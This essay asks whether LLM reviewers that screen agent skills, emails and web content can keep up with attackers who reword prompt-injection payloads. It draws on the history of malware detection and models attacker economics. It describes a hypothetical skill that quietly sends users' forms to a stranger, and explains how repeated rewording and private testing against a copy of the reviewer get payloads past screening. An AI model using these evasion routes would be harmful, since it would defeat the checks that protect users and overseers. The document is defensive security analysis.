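# Can language model reviewers keep up with attackers who rewrite their text? The evidence from malware detection

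## What language model reviewers check, and what it would mean for them to win

An LLM reviewer is a large language model, or a smaller text classifier, that reads content and decides whether to allow or block it. Companies put these reviewers between outside text and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with a person's files, accounts and software. An agent takes direction from text, so ordinary prose can do to it roughly what a malicious program does to a computer. Prose written to make an agent act against its user's interests is a natural-language payload. An attacker can easily reword a payload after every block, and whether reviewers can keep up is an open question. Antivirus companies have faced the same question about malicious programs since the 1980s, so their record is far longer than that of language model reviewers.

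### A skill on its way to an agent

In the open format Agent Skills, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for some task. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a harmless example, a skill that lets the company's model Claude fill in PDF forms. Its SKILL.md points to a second file with the form-filling instructions, and the folder also contains a short Python script that lists the fields in a form.

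Suppose a developer submits a skill like this to ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent named OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw, the marketplace packs the folder into one archive and computes its hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. It looks up the hash in the database of VirusTotal, Google's threat-scanning service. If the database has no verdict, the marketplace uploads the archive to VirusTotal, where an LLM reviewer called Code Insight reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts and other files. Code Insight summarises what the package does that affects security, including whether it downloads and runs outside code, touches sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. The marketplace automatically approves a skill judged benign, keeps a suspicious one available with a warning, and immediately blocks downloads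 of a malicious one. It repeats the scan every day.

The PDF skill passes review, and a user installs it. The agent then loads the skill's name and description every time it starts. When the user asks for help with, say, a tax form, the agent reads all of SKILL.md and then the form-filling instructions, and it may run the Python script without reading it. The agent does all this with whatever access to files and accounts the user has given it.

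A malicious version of the skill could fill in the form just as well and also send a copy to a stranger. Its code need not look unusual, since many legitimate skills read documents and use the network. The reviewer therefore has to judge from the meaning of the instructions whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. Older scanners look for a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies known malicious content, and here they often have nothing to match. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a skill file that told agents to send out access keys under the pretence of maintenance. When they wrote, the file had been active for nearly two months and no antivirus engine had detected it, but Code Insight identified the theft. Both authors work at Google, which sells Code Insight, and a few chosen cases give no detection rate, but the cases do explain why marketplaces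 turned to language models.

Other products besides marketplaces also screen text this way. Google's assistant Gemini checks emails and documents before using them, and Google tells users that if one message in a batch is malicious, Gemini may leave it out of its answer or decline to answer. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes these checks as a mixture of trained classifiers and prompted language models, which Google updates with variants of each newly discovered attack. When Claude operates a web browser, Anthropic runs classifiers over all the untrusted content that reaches the model. Coding agents read instruction and settings files kept in a software project's code repository, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra want companies to treat those files as rigorously as compiled malware. A reviewer of email or web pages has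 to answer while the user waits, whereas a marketplace can take longer to reach a verdict and revise it the next day.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

These reviewers guard against prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. David C attributes this weakness to the model receiving the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicting what comes next from all of it. Databases had a comparable flaw, SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent by keeping commands and data strictly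 apart, but a language model doesn't enforce that separation. A reviewer that is itself a language model has the same weakness, because it also reads the injected instructions.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules, such as a refusal to help with weapons. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a jailbreaker is the system's primary user, while indirect prompt injection depends on someone altering outside material that the system will take in. (Usage varies, and NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker.) In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued that confusing the two causes practical problems. A filter trained on jailbreaks learns to recognise requests for forbidden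 content, so it can miss an injected request to forward the latest sales figures, which contains nothing forbidden and would be legitimate if it came from the user.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer sorts a set of items. Its detection rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Both also depend partly on judgment about what counts as a flag. On a marketplace like ClawHub, for example, a "suspicious" verdict warns but does not block, and somebody has to decide whether to count it.

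The reliability of an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are malicious. The table shows the results for two base rates when a reviewer with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% checks 10,000 items.

| | 2% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items | 200 | 10 |
| Caught | 190 | 9.5 on average |
| Missed | 10 | 0.5 on average |
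| Harmless items flagged | 196 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 49% | 4.5% |

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). When b is small, harmless items far outnumber malicious ones, so the share depends mainly on f. At a base rate of 0.1%, perfect detection would raise the share only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the reviewer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, roughly 1/200 of the rate in the example.

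The same reviewer does much better when judged by the risk to users. At the 2% base rate, it approves 9,614 items, of which 10 are malicious. A user who picks an approved item at random has about a 1 in 960 chance of getting a malicious one, compared with 1 in 50 without screening.

In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the argument about alarms to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right.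 Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, though no one had then run such experiments in computer security.

A base rate of 2% is realistic for at least one marketplace, where *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. Elsewhere the rate may be far lower, and inside a careful organisation it may be zero. In November 2026, Alfred and Bob ran a scanner over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their small firm's agents used or might install (*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). They read all 276 findings of high or critical severity and found nothing malicious. Seven findings pointed to real but known risks, and the other 269 were false, some of them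 triggered by text that warned agents against injected instructions. The scanner used fixed rules, with its language model mode switched off, so the result doesn't measure how well LLM reviewers perform. But when nothing is malicious, every accusation of malice is a false alarm, including any made by an LLM reviewer.

Small tests cannot show whether a false-positive rate is low enough. The scanner that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built, which combines LLM judges with fixed rules, raised no critical alarms on 100 popular skills. A reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills would also raise no alarms on a sample of 100 about one time in eight. Their detectors also caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but the researchers had found those skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so the catch rate leaves out any malicious skills it missed.

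### Attackers who try again

All of this arithmetic assumes that the reviewer's detection rate is fixed. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Axelsson's intruders do not adapt in this way, although Axelsson expected that the more savvy real ones would. NIST distinguishes attackers by how much they know about a model, from full knowledge, including its internal parameters, to minimal knowledge. Even an attacker who knows almost nothing can learn from the reviewer's verdicts, and a public marketplace has good reasons to show its verdicts to everyone.

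Attackers can improve their odds just by submitting more versions. If a reviewer misses 5% of malicious items, and each version has an independent chance of slipping past, an attacker who submits twenty versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The assumption of independence is crude. Very similar versions will tend to fail together, which lowers the attacker's chance, while learning from each failure should raise it.

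So a score needs a description of the attacker used in the test. A static evaluation tests a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive evaluation tests it against attackers who change their attack in response, and usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed despite the defence. Anthropic's browser tests used an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. A 95% detection rate on last year's attacks is a different finding from a 5% attack success rate against such an attacker.

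### Four meanings of winning

People who disagree about LLM reviewers often hold them to different standards. The strictest standard is to catch every attack. Willison applies it when he calls 99% detection a failing grade in security, because an attacker's whole job is to find the remaining 1%. Companies that run reviewers do not claim to meet this standard. OpenClaw calls its scanning "not a silver bullet", Gavish writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and David C thinks it may never go away entirely. Reviewers already fail this standard by their operators' own account. It is still the right standard where one miss would be ruinous, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

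A reviewer might also win by keeping misses low at a tolerable false-positive rate. The tolerable rate depends on who deals with the alarms. In the worked example, when 2% of skills are bad, a moderator reads 386 flagged skills and finds 190 bad ones, which seems worth the work. When 0.1% are bad, the moderator reads about 209 to find nine or ten. An email assistant has no moderator behind it, so each false alarm harms the user, whose message goes missing from the summary. Misses also have to stay low once attackers begin to adapt, which a static evaluation cannot establish.

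Defenders can win without blocking every attack if they make attacks cost more than they earn. Malware researchers have worked through this calculation for the cost of new variants. Blocking nineteen versions out of twenty may be enough against a thief who spends a day on each, but it may be useless against one whose language model writes them for pennies. Reviewers aren't the only thing that raises attackers' costs. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and that a defender who logs failed attempts may catch them while they do. An attack also earns little if it reaches an agent with no access to money or secrets.

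The least demanding standard is that the reviewer be a useful layer in a system that can survive misses. The system's designers assume that some payloads will get through and restrict what an agent can do afterwards. Willison calls this limiting the "blast radius", and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe it as giving agents the least access they need. The reviewer wins if the system suffers clearly less harm with it than without it, which a defender can test directly. According to Gavish, Google does this by running simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs, once with a defence switched on and once with it off. Anthropic published a similar comparison for its browser agent. The adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced, when it had no added safeguards. The original safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered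 it to 1.4%. Those safeguards also steer the model after an alarm, so the reduction isn't due to the classifiers alone. A layer can even do harm if people become less careful because of it, and OpenClaw warns its users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

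## 1984 to 2001: viruses that changed their appearance, and scanners that ran them

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student, showed a security seminar a program that inserted copies of itself into other programs. Running any of those programs could spread the copies further. Len Adleman suggested calling the program a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that it took eight hours to write, and that in five trials on a shared computer it gained every access right on the system within an hour. Cohen's definition of a virus allowed each copy to be "possibly evolved", so it already covered malicious code that changes as it spreads.

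### Cohen's theorem

Cohen (1984) also proved, in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, that no program can decide correctly, for every program it inspects, whether that program is a virus.

Suppose a perfect detector, D, exists. A programmer can then write a program, C, that first runs D on C. If D classifies C as a virus, C stops without infecting anything, so D is wrong. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects another program, so D is wrong again. D therefore can't be perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so every detector misjudges some program or never finishes judging it.

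Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will finish running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer it in every case. If a program that infects nothing is followed by a routine that infects files, the combination behaves as a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem. Changing the definition of "virus" doesn't help, because a more general result, Rice's theorem, rules out a perfect test for almost any interesting behaviour of programs.

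Cohen also used the contradiction to show that no program can decide in every case whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. A virus can have an enormous number of versions, because harmless statements can be inserted between the ones it needs. Judging programs by their behaviour does not avoid the problem, since a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. Under Cohen's definition, even a compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

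### Known viruses can be hard too

Antivirus companies usually have a sample of the virus they want to detect, but *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that even a fully analysed sample is not always enough. Each copy of the paper's imaginary virus contains a replaceable routine, which may be any program, and runs it to decide whether to spread. For any detector, there is therefore a possible copy whose routine is that detector. This copy spreads only if the detector clears it, so the detector misjudges it just as D misjudges C. The result strengthens Cohen's proof that every detector fails on some virus, by showing that a single virus can make every detector fail.

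Their virus needs room for a program of any length. Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, considered known viruses of limited length. A perfect detector for these can exist, but it may be too slow to use. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Spinellis's virus carries a formula, a counter and a mark. Each generation tries the next combination of values and sets the mark if the formula is true. The formula "(x or y) and not x" has four combinations, and the virus sets the mark when it reaches x false and y true. A formula with N variables has 2^N combinations.

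A detector may then receive a copy whose counter has reached its end and whose mark is set. To decide whether this copy could descend from the original virus, the detector has to determine whether any combination satisfies the formula. This problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

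### What the theorems leave possible

All these proofs rely on borderline cases between infected and harmless programs, and a scanner can be wrong about those and still be practical. Spinellis points out that a scanner could ignore the counter and the mark, and flag every file that contains the virus's copying routine. It would then run in time proportional to the length of the file, but would wrongly flag some copies that the virus could never produce. Users would probably tolerate that. Chess and White likewise doubt that anyone would object if a scanner flagged an inert program so closely related to a working virus. They consider detection acceptable if it catches every working copy, and preferably some minor variants, while flagging almost none of the innocent programs that people actually have.

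Evans notes that a detector can still be right nearly all the time, and that its makers can trade misses against false alarms. They can also modify a suspicious program so that it can't do harm, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory, but this doesn't help defenders in practice, because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, far too many for any detector to check.

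An agent skill can contain scripts, so Cohen's theorem applies directly to part of what an LLM reviewer reads. No reviewer can catch every malicious script without ever raising a false alarm, but the theorem does not determine how many attacks a good reviewer would miss.

Cohen also observed that some scheme can detect any particular virus, but that a virus can be written to get around any particular scheme. Cohen's sample virus wrote the number 1234567 at the start of each file it infected, to avoid infecting it again. A computer that refused to run files starting with that number would be safe from the virus until somebody released a version with a different number. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving in this way, and did not predict which side would come out ahead.

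### Signatures, encryption and mutation engines

The first antivirus products worked much like Cohen's example. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) recounts that early viruses copied themselves unchanged. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of it and in no other program. This sequence became the virus's signature, and the scanner searched each program on the computer for all the signatures it had.

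Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the time, and by November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then a common operating system for PCs. Antivirus companies saved time by searching only the places where viruses usually attached themselves, such as the beginning and end of a file or the instructions that ran first.

Virus writers responded by encrypting the virus's body, the part that copies the virus and does any damage. A short decryption routine restores the body in memory when the infected program runs. In Nachenberg's example, moving each letter one place along the alphabet turns VIRUS into WJSVT, and moving it two places gives XKTWU. If the virus uses a different key for each copy, the stored body looks different every time. But the decryption routine had to stay unencrypted, and in these viruses it was the same in every copy, so scanners searched for the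 routine instead.

That solution caused false alarms. Many decryption routines were very short, with perhaps 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a signature that short is more likely to match a harmless program by accident. Some scanners therefore checked each match by trying to undo the encryption and looking for the virus underneath. This often worked because most encrypted viruses used simple ciphers.

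Polymorphic malware removed the fixed decryption routine. It encrypts a body that never changes, and for each infection a component called a mutation engine writes a new routine to decrypt it. Each new routine does the same job with different instructions, and the more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of them.

At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each difficult engine. A specialist had to analyse the virus thoroughly, and the resulting program slowed the scanner, sometimes mistook legitimate code for a decryption routine, and could miss infections. *Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes tests of scanners against viruses built with an early engine, the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine. Most scanners missed some of the infected files, sometimes as many as 10%. If a user kept replacing the detected files with clean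 backups, even a 10% miss rate could eventually leave every file infected and undetected, because the missed copies could keep spreading.

### Generic decryption

By 1997 several companies had adopted a more general solution, generic decryption. The scanner runs the suspect file until the virus decrypts itself, rather than trying to recognise the decryption routine or break the cipher.

The scanner runs the file in an emulator, a computer simulated in software, where it can't damage the real machine. This was an early kind of sandbox. The emulator starts with the instruction that a real processor would execute first. In an infected file, the instructions soon lead to the decryption routine, which begins to restore the virus's body in the simulated memory. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed. When enough of the body is there, an ordinary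 signature matches it. The scanner can then name the exact virus, and it is much less likely to raise a false alarm because it matches the body instead of one of countless decryption routines.

It is difficult to decide when the scanner should stop running a file, because most files are clean and will never match a signature. Nachenberg estimates that running each file for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no ordinary user would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be quick, but it would miss viruses whose decryption routines contain many instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares the choice to the halting problem, since deciding when to stop means determining whether a program might still decrypt a virus if it ran for longer. Each product had its own rule for when to stop.

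Despite this, Nachenberg reports that generic decryption let researchers update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, so defenders now needed far less time than attackers. Nachenberg gives no measurements to support these figures and worked for Symantec, an antivirus company. Ször and Ferrie later gave similar figures of a few minutes to a few days for the researcher and weeks or months for the virus writer, but they also worked for Symantec.

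Nachenberg acknowledged that generic decryption could not detect some classes of polymorphic virus, which were potentially no harder to write than the others. One problem was that processor models behave differently, so a virus might decrypt itself on some real computers but not in the emulator, and the scanner would miss it. Emulating about 20 types of processor for every file would have made the product too slow to use.

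Where generic decryption worked, it relied on an invariant, something an attack cannot change without ceasing to work. A mutation engine could give a polymorphic virus any number of decryption routines, but every routine had to restore the same body. It had to do so before the body could run, because a processor can't execute encrypted instructions. The scanner could therefore ignore the differences between routines and wait for the decrypted body.

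### When the body changes too

Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body with each copy while keeping its function. It does not need encryption, so running it in an emulator may not reveal a familiar body. Ször and Ferrie distinguish polymorphic viruses, whose decrypted body a scanner can capture at some point while they run, from complex metamorphic viruses, which never expose such a body.

Having many forms did not by itself make a virus hard to detect. Ghost, from 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in any order, giving 3,628,800 versions, but a signature could still catch it because the subroutines themselves stayed the same. Regswap, from 1998, kept its instructions but changed which registers (small storage slots inside a processor) they used. A signature with blanks where the registers varied could match it.

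Other viruses left less for a signature to match by combining several kinds of change, such as replacing instructions with equivalent ones and adding instructions that had no effect. Evol, from July 2000, also changed constant values in its code, and signatures based on those values failed after the third generation. Zmist mixed its own code into that of the program it infected. Ször and Ferrie considered it one of the most complex viruses written up to then.

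Scanner developers looked for other regularities. Zmist sometimes enlarged one section of a program in memory but not on disk. A scanner could check for this mismatch, but some harmless compressed programs have it too. A scanner could look for viruses that only added jumps and useless instructions by translating the file into separate instructions, skipping the padding and checking whether the important instructions came in the expected order. For more complex viruses, scanners again needed an emulator, this time to watch for characteristic requests to the operating system.

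These methods required more work and gave less certain results. Most antivirus products still sometimes missed copies of ACG, an older metamorphic virus, even though it appeared regularly in product tests. According to Ször and Ferrie, adding detection for a single virus could easily slow scanning by 5–15%, even if that virus existed only in researchers' collections. Shortcuts often caused too many false alarms. To detect a virus perfectly, a scanner would have to recover the virus's essential instructions from any copy.

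Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, gave a reason to think a scanner might manage this. A metamorphic virus has to analyse its own code to rewrite it, and the next copy must do the same, so the virus can't use any disguise that would defeat its own analysis. Defenders who learn how the virus analyses itself can analyse it the same way and perhaps apply its rewriting rules in reverse. They first need a sample to work out those rules, so a new virus still has a head start.

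Lakhotia and colleagues (2005) tried the idea on Evol, a virus that most scanners could by then detect. Evol always makes its code longer when it rewrites itself, so a program that reverses the rewriting must eventually stop. The researchers did not know whether every copy would shrink to the same code, which a signature would need.

The Etap virus both shrank and expanded its code. It simplified the code before each rewrite, since otherwise it would have grown with every generation. Fiñones and Fernandez (2006), in *Solving the metamorphic puzzle*, describe how a scanner can make the same simplifications and then look for the instructions that all copies share. They call this the perfect solution for Etap but very hard to implement. Searches for text or behaviour were easier to build but prone to false positives.

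Metamorphic viruses caused less trouble than theory suggested. Venkatachalam and Stamp note in *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses* that relatively few appeared outside laboratories and that none proved especially difficult in practice. They also built a generator whose output met the conditions of another NP-completeness proof, this one about detecting viruses without running them. Two commercial scanners missed the rewritten viruses, but a statistical model of instruction order, trained on other copies from the same generator, separated them from normal programs without error. The test used only 40 normal files at a time, and the viruses did not adapt to the model. Venkatachalam and Stamp also cite another study in which a practical generator evaded both signatures and this type of model. Their experiment therefore shows that a hardness proof can overstate the practical difficulty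 of detection, but not that this defence would work against every generator.

### What a natural-language payload cannot change

The part of a natural-language payload that stays the same across rewrites could be its wording, its meaning or its effect. Wording is the weakest candidate, because the same request to send a document somewhere can be phrased in countless ways. A signature can catch a payload that attackers reuse word for word, but they don't have to build a mutation engine to vary it, because an ordinary language model can rephrase it.

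Checking the text's meaning looks more promising. An agent has to interpret a payload well enough to act on it, much as a processor has to receive decrypted instructions, so a reviewer that interprets text as the agent does should be able to find the same request. Generic decryption relied on similar reasoning, but processors follow a precise specification, and small differences between processor models could still defeat an emulator. Two language models can differ far more in how they interpret a passage, and one model may interpret it differently when its context contains other text. Cohen wrote in 1987 that "information only has meaning in its interpretation", because the same data can be inert in one system and a program in another.

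A shared understanding of the text may still not be enough to tell whether it is malicious. The same words can be legitimate when they come from the user and an attack when they come from a stranger, as with the injected request for sales figures, so the reviewer also needs to know who wrote them and what the user wanted.

The effect is the hardest thing for an attacker to give up. A thief who wants a document has to receive the document or its contents. But the effect happens only when the agent acts, so a reviewer that reads the text beforehand has to predict it. The malicious PDF skill's author can change the instructions and the excuse for them with every submission, but a copy of the user's form still has to go to the stranger.

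## 2002 to 2014: the cost of a new variant against the cost of detecting it

The metamorphic viruses of around 2000 carried their own rewriting code, so a defender who had one copy could study how it would change. In the following decade, criminals who spread malware for profit kept the rewriting program to themselves and sent victims only its output, which was an easier way to make every copy different.

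### A new file for every victim

Attackers usually used a packer, a program that compresses or encrypts another program and adds a short routine to restore it in memory. Software companies also use packers, to save space or discourage copying. Repacking the same malware with different settings produces a file with different bytes and a different hash, although the program inside is the same. A web server can repack the malware automatically, so no two visitors download the same file.

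Defenders can't examine the code of a packer that never leaves the attacker's server. They can collect its output and look for patterns, but once they find a pattern, the attacker can switch to another packer. Running a file in an emulator can still reveal the program inside, as it did with polymorphic viruses, if the emulator can handle the packer's code.

The number of malicious programs grew rapidly. Symantec (2009) reported that it wrote more than 1.6 million signatures in 2008, over 60% of all the signatures it had ever written. Computerwoche's *Malware boom targets Web surfers* gives a figure of 624,000 for 2007. Symantec also found more than 240 million distinct new malicious programs in 2009, twice as many as in 2008 (Global Security Mag, *Cybercrime’s Financial and Geographic Growth Shows No Slowdown*). That implies about 120 million new programs in 2008, or about 75 for each new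 signature. The ratio is rough, since older signatures catch some new programs and others escape detection, but Symantec was clearly not writing a signature for every program.

AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus products, counted far fewer new files than Symantec. It recorded 17.5 million in 2010, according to Softpedia's *Rough estimate is 12 million new variants per month*. The figure in that title is the rate for 2014. AV-TEST itself reported 143,974,553 new files for 2015. Symantec's count for 2009 is almost fourteen times AV-TEST's for 2010, so the totals depend heavily on how each organisation collects and counts files.

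None of these totals measures how much new malware people were writing. When AV-TEST's collection passed 22 million files, Graham Cluley pointed out in *AV-Test.org's malware count exceeds 22 million* that the vast majority were minor variants of existing malware. A server that sends a different file to each of a thousand visitors adds a thousand to the count, but it is one attack. The number also did not keep rising. AV-TEST's figures for 2022, reported by Neowin (2022), add up to about 72.5 million new samples for Windows, macOS, Linux and Android, half the total for 2015.

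### Symantec's 45%

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president of information security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus software "is dead". He estimated that it caught 45% of cyberattacks, according to ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead*. The remark drew attention because antivirus products brought in 40% of Symantec's revenue, as PBS noted. But most specialists thought antivirus had lost its primacy seven or eight years earlier, Hackett (2014) wrote in *No, anti-virus software isn’t dead (yet)*.

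The 45% was an estimate given in an interview, and it depends on what Dye counted as an attack. Symantec was also changing its business from keeping attackers out to detecting and responding to them once they were in, and a low figure for antivirus helped to justify the change. PBS also cited RedSocks, a Dutch malware detection company, which found that antivirus software missed more than 25% of malicious files in early 2014. Antivirus software could miss a quarter of files and still miss 55% of attacks, because some files reach far more victims than others and some attacks involve no malicious file.

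A scanner will also miss most new files on the day they appear if malware authors test their files on scanners first and release only those that pass. This is true even if the scanner would have caught nearly all the versions they threw away.

### Testing in private

Legitimate scanning services such as VirusTotal run an uploaded file through many antivirus products and share it with the companies that make them, so a malware author who tests a file there gives defenders a sample. Scan4You opened in 2009 and sold the same kind of test. It let customers upload files anonymously and promised to share nothing with antivirus companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Paganini (2018) reported in *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* that it could check a file against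 as many as 40 antivirus products.

Scan4You charged 15 cents for a single scan, or $30 a month for 100,000 scans, according to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* by Trend Micro, an antivirus company that helped the FBI with the case. Trend Micro estimated that the service earned at most $15,000 a month in 2013. Its customers caused far larger losses. One used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops in the United States, and a single retailer spent about $292 million as a result. The developer of Citadel, a malware kit, connected the kit directly to Scan4You so that users could run tests without visiting the website. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses.

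The FBI arrested Scan4You's two main operators in 2017. A jury convicted one of them, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018, and the court sentenced him to 14 years and put the losses at $20.5 billion. Trend Micro expected customers to move to the largest remaining competitor but saw no considerable growth there, and concluded that most had apparently stopped using such services. The company could see only scans that checked its own database of web addresses, so it might have missed customers who went elsewhere.

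The trade was still active in May 2025, when American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains that offered private scanner tests and "crypting", the disguising of malware to get it past antivirus software. Investigators had bought the services undercover and linked them to known ransomware groups, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Dutch police told The Record that one of the services, AVCheck, was among the largest of its kind.

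### What a private test is worth

A simple model shows why criminals would pay for these tests. Its numbers are invented for illustration, except for the price of a scan.

Suppose an attacker publishes malicious skills on a marketplace. Each variant costs c to make. Each submission also uses up an account that costs r, because the marketplace eventually closes the account, whatever the reviewer's first verdict. The reviewer blocks a submission with probability d. A variant that gets through reaches N users before the marketplace removes it, and the attacker gains v from each user with probability q.

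A variant that gets through is therefore worth N·q·v on average. The attacker needs an average of 1/(1 − d) submissions to get one through, so publishing pays when

N·q·v > (c + r)/(1 − d)

Let N be 1,000, q 0.1%, v $50, c $1 and r $20. The expected gain is $50. With no reviewer, the attack costs $21 and is profitable. A reviewer that blocks 45% of submissions, Dye's figure for antivirus, raises the cost to only $38, so the attack is still profitable. At 95%, the cost is $420 and the attacker loses $370. The attacker breaks even at a detection rate of 58%, so in this example even a mediocre reviewer can make the attack unprofitable.

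With private testing, the attacker makes variants until one passes the test, then submits only that one. At a detection rate of 95%, this still takes about twenty variants, but it uses up one account instead of twenty. If s is the price of a test, the cost becomes r + (c + s)/(1 − d). At 15 cents a test, the twenty variants and their tests cost $23 and the account costs $20.

| Attacker's situation | Expected cost of getting one variant through |
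|---|---|
| No reviewer | $21 |
| Reviewer blocks 95%, no private testing | $420 |
| Reviewer blocks 95%, no private testing, variants cost nothing to make | $400 |
| Reviewer blocks 95%, private testing | $43 |
| Reviewer blocks 95%, private testing, variants cost nothing to make | $23 |

With private testing, the attack is profitable again, and the reviewer would have to block more than 96% of variants to prevent that. The table also shows that free variants cut the attacker's cost almost in half with private testing, while without it the attacker still pays $400, all of it for accounts. In this model, cheap rewriting by language models mainly benefits attackers who can find out the verdict before they submit.

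The calculation assumes that the private test gives the same verdict as the real reviewer. This was reasonable for antivirus software, because anyone could buy a copy and run it. But a marketplace can keep its LLM reviewer on its own servers. An attacker then has to practise on a substitute model, which may judge a text differently, or learn from real submissions, using up an account each time. The calculation also assumes, crudely, that each variant has an independent chance of passing.

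Defenders have two other ways to make the attack unprofitable, and both work even when the attacker tests in private. The first is to remove the skill sooner, which reduces N. If the marketplace removes it after 500 users instead of 1,000, the expected gain falls to $25, below the $43 cost. This is one benefit of rescanning skills daily, as ClawHub does. The second is to make accounts more expensive. In the example, an attack tested in private becomes unprofitable once an account costs more than $27.

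Criminals can buy accounts, so the cost of an account is its market price. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe how a Twitter spammer got accounts. Specialists registered them in bulk, hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, and using foreign SIM cards to receive verification codes by text message. Each extra check raises the price but doesn't make fake accounts impossible to get, and honest developers have to pass the same checks. The same reasoning applies to signatures that identify a program's publisher. These signatures are worth more when the publisher has a reputation to lose.

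### Spam filters and the identity of the sender

Spam filters faced attackers who rewrote ordinary prose long before LLM reviewers did. In the early 2000s, many filters learned statistically which words were more common in spam than in other mail, and spammers responded by varying their words. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that content filters forced spammers to build software that made each message distinct. The paper studied Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Storm's operators sent each computer a message template and lists of words and addresses, and the computer assembled a different message for every recipient.

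Filters could also refuse mail from computers with a record of sending spam, regardless of the message's text. Mail providers shared blacklists of these computers, so spammers turned to botnets for a supply of computers that were not yet listed. Kanich and colleagues monitored one blacklist while Storm was sending spam. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam. The rest of the listed computers appeared a median of 1.5 hours after they received their instructions.

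Most of the domains that Storm targeted let through a smaller share of its mail from a computer once that computer was on the blacklist. The blacklist may not explain the whole drop, because filters may also have learned to recognise the messages by then. Providers combined evidence from the blacklist and from message content in different ways. Hotmail rejected most of Storm's mail at delivery, whereas Gmail accepted a good part of it and moved it to the junk folder later. Many smaller domains seemed to have no effective defence.

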